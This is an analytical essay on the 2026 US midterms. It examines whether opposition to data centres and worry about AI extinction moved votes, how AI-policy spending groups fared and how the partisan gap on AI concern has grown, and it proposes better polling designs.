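Exit polls suggest that data centres mattered to many voters in the congressional elections. In NBC's poll, 23% called them a crucial factor in their vote and another 33% called them a major one (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. But voters could name any number of major factors. In the same CBS report, roughly nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

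Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won difficult races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. The president of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that works to elect candidates, said Husted's support for tax breaks had helped Brown win. Gina Hinojosa won in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott had already stopped issuing new permits.

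He may be right, but Democrats won nearly everywhere that night. Trump's approval was 38% in the early CBS exit polls, and Democrats took a Senate seat in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes strong national headwinds against Republicans as well as a revolt against the technology industry. Most Republicans told CBS that they opposed a data centre in their area, but most of them still voted Republican, so for these voters, at least, the issue did not outweigh party.

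The best evidence for an effect on voting comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 48% of people who opposed a local data centre planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Much of that gap exists because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but the researchers still found a link after accounting for party, ideology and demographics.

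Even so, the headline goes further than the data. A voter who had lost patience with Trump might turn against both his party and the data centres he promotes, in which case data centres did not change her vote. Researchers could get closer to the cause by comparing how far the vote moved towards Democrats in places with a proposed data centre and in similar places without one. If data centres won Ohio for Brown, he should have gained most where companies wanted to build them.

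NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) describes two rival networks that spent money on the elections to influence AI regulation. Public First, which shares its name with the London polling firm, wants stricter regulation and has money from Anthropic and others. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen, wants light regulation. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

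Both networks claimed success, but neither's results are strong evidence of what voters want. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who had hardly any record on AI. Its best-known victory was in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. On the other side, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, will both enter Congress.

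Politicians' behaviour after taking the money is more informative. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Donalds evidently saw some advantage, or at least little danger, in supporting the rules.

Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won easily in Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology bosses were building bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction". That shows a successful politician considers the subject safe to mention, but not that it won him any votes. The exit polls reported so far can't settle that question because they covered data centres and whether AI does more harm than good, not extinction.

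### How the parties have moved apart

Liberals have overtaken conservatives in worry about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's polling, the share who were worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

Worry about AI in everyday life shows a similar reversal. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks the share of people who are more concerned than excited about its growing use. In 2023, that was 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. By 2025 the parties were level, and in June 2026 the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose share rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose share fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

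Politico's mid-September poll found the parties closer on extinction. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a significant risk. Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote, which puts many moderates on both sides, so we would expect a smaller gap than between liberals and conservatives. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

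The gaps in 2026 were larger after the middle of September:

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | February–March | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| More concerned than excited about the growth of AI (AI Policy Institute) | June | 61% | 52% | 9 |
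| Significant risk or near certainty that AI destroys humanity (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 13–15 September | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| High risk of extinction (ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos) | October | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The table does not show whether opinion changed because Trump called the warnings a hoax on 14 September. No question appears in it twice, and differences in wording alone could account for the larger gaps.

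The parties also differ on data centres, though majorities of both usually oppose having one nearby. In Gallup's March poll, 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were opposed. In the August survey in The Conversation, the figures were 76% and 52%. ABC and its partners asked in October about new data centres anywhere in the country, and the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that 76% of Democrats and about half of Republicans opposed them.

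Republicans seem to feel less strongly about local data centres. In Pew's autumn survey, 75% of people backing Democratic candidates disliked politicians who support data centres near them, and 5% liked them. Among people backing Republicans, 44% disliked such politicians, 14% liked them and 42% did not mind either way. A Republican politician therefore risks less than a Democrat by supporting a data centre, but still has more to lose than to gain.

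### How leaders divide their followers

Most people don't have time to study AI policy, so they take their views on it partly from politicians they trust, and they move away from the views of politicians they dislike. When leaders of both parties agree, their supporters tend to move together. When the leaders disagree, the most committed supporters usually diverge first, because they follow politics most closely and care most about siding with their party. The movement Pew found among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans fits this pattern.

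Climate change is the best-known example of an issue becoming more partisan. Republican and Democratic voters were much closer on it in the 1990s than they are now. In Pew's autumn survey, environment and climate policy was very important to 66% of people supporting Democrats and 15% of those supporting Republicans, a gap of 51 points. For AI the gap was 20 points, 54% to 34%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so some of the AI gap has nothing to do with AI. AI is much less divisive than climate change is now, but it could become more divisive, as climate change did.

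The fight over fracking, which extracts gas by forcing water into rock, may be a closer comparison for data centres. Alex Beauchamp of the environmental group Food and Water Watch says data centres remind him of the early days of that fight, when he recalls many Republicans being angry because fracking threatened local water. New York banned fracking in 2014, and he expected other states to follow. Instead, lobbyists and Republican officials presented the campaign against fracking as a green plot against energy production and workers, and only five states now have a ban.

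The division over AI is more likely to have started with Trump's return to office in January 2025, after which he sided openly with the AI industry, than with his "hoax" post or the Sanders moratorium bill of March 2026. Both came too late, because Republicans and Democrats had already drawn level in Pew's surveys by 2025. Republicans still heard mixed messages after Trump's return. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described prominent Trump allies who wanted AI restrained, and found worry about it in both parties.

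Either the post or the bill could have widened the gap since. The jump in the table after 14 September suggests it was the post, but conservatives were about as worried about extinction in September 2026 as in 2023. If Trump had persuaded them that the danger was a hoax, their worry should have fallen, unless it had risen over the summer and then dropped back. By signing the accords soon afterwards, Trump also signalled to his supporters that AI needs controls.

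The bill seems to have had little effect so far on conservatives who dislike data centres. According to Teirstein and Yoder, 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans, even though conservatives should have been the first to reject a cause associated with Sanders. Abbott, a Trump ally, halted permits in Texas five months after Sanders announced his bill. Republican opposition was lower in The Conversation's August survey than in Gallup's March survey, but the two used different samples and wording. Even if opposition did fall, the reason might be that Trump praised data centres, rather than that Sanders attacked them.

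The risk of data centres becoming a partisan issue may now be greater. Before November, Republicans could oppose data centres without going against their party. Now Democrats have won an election partly on the issue and want to use it again, which gives Republican leaders a reason to describe it as a Democratic cause.

### What would settle it

YouGov, Pew and Gallup already ask suitable questions and mainly need to keep asking them in the same words. YouGov should ask its question about the end of the human race every few months and report the results by party. Pew's next summer survey would extend a series that began in 2021, and Gallup could repeat its data centre question in March 2027. If the hoax post is working, Republican concern should fall while Democratic concern holds steady. A fall in both parties would more likely mean that news coverage had shifted to other topics, as it did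 after 2023.

The samples need to be larger than usual. With n people from each party in each poll, the margin of error on a change in the gap between the parties is roughly

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / n).

A typical poll of 1,000 adults might include 400 people from each party, which gives a margin of error of almost 10 points on any change in the party gap between two such polls. If the gap grew from 9 points to 16, the pollster could not rule out chance. With 1,600 people from each party, the margin falls to about 5 points.

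Repeated polls still can't separate Trump's influence from Sanders's, since both move Republican opinion in the same direction. Researchers could separate them by showing people one proposal, such as a year's halt to data centre construction, and randomly attributing it to Sanders, Abbott or nobody. Other respondents would read the same warning about extinction, with or without Trump's reply. A fall in Republican support when Sanders's name appeared would confirm the worry that his bill could lead Republicans to associate the whole subject with him, and the responses to Abbott's name would show whether a Republican can reverse that effect.

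Pollsters should also track support for safety rules separately from worry about AI, because Democrats and Republicans can differ in how worried they are and still want the same law. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a further rise in Democratic worry could not make up for the harm that a fall in Republican support would do to the chances of a federal law.
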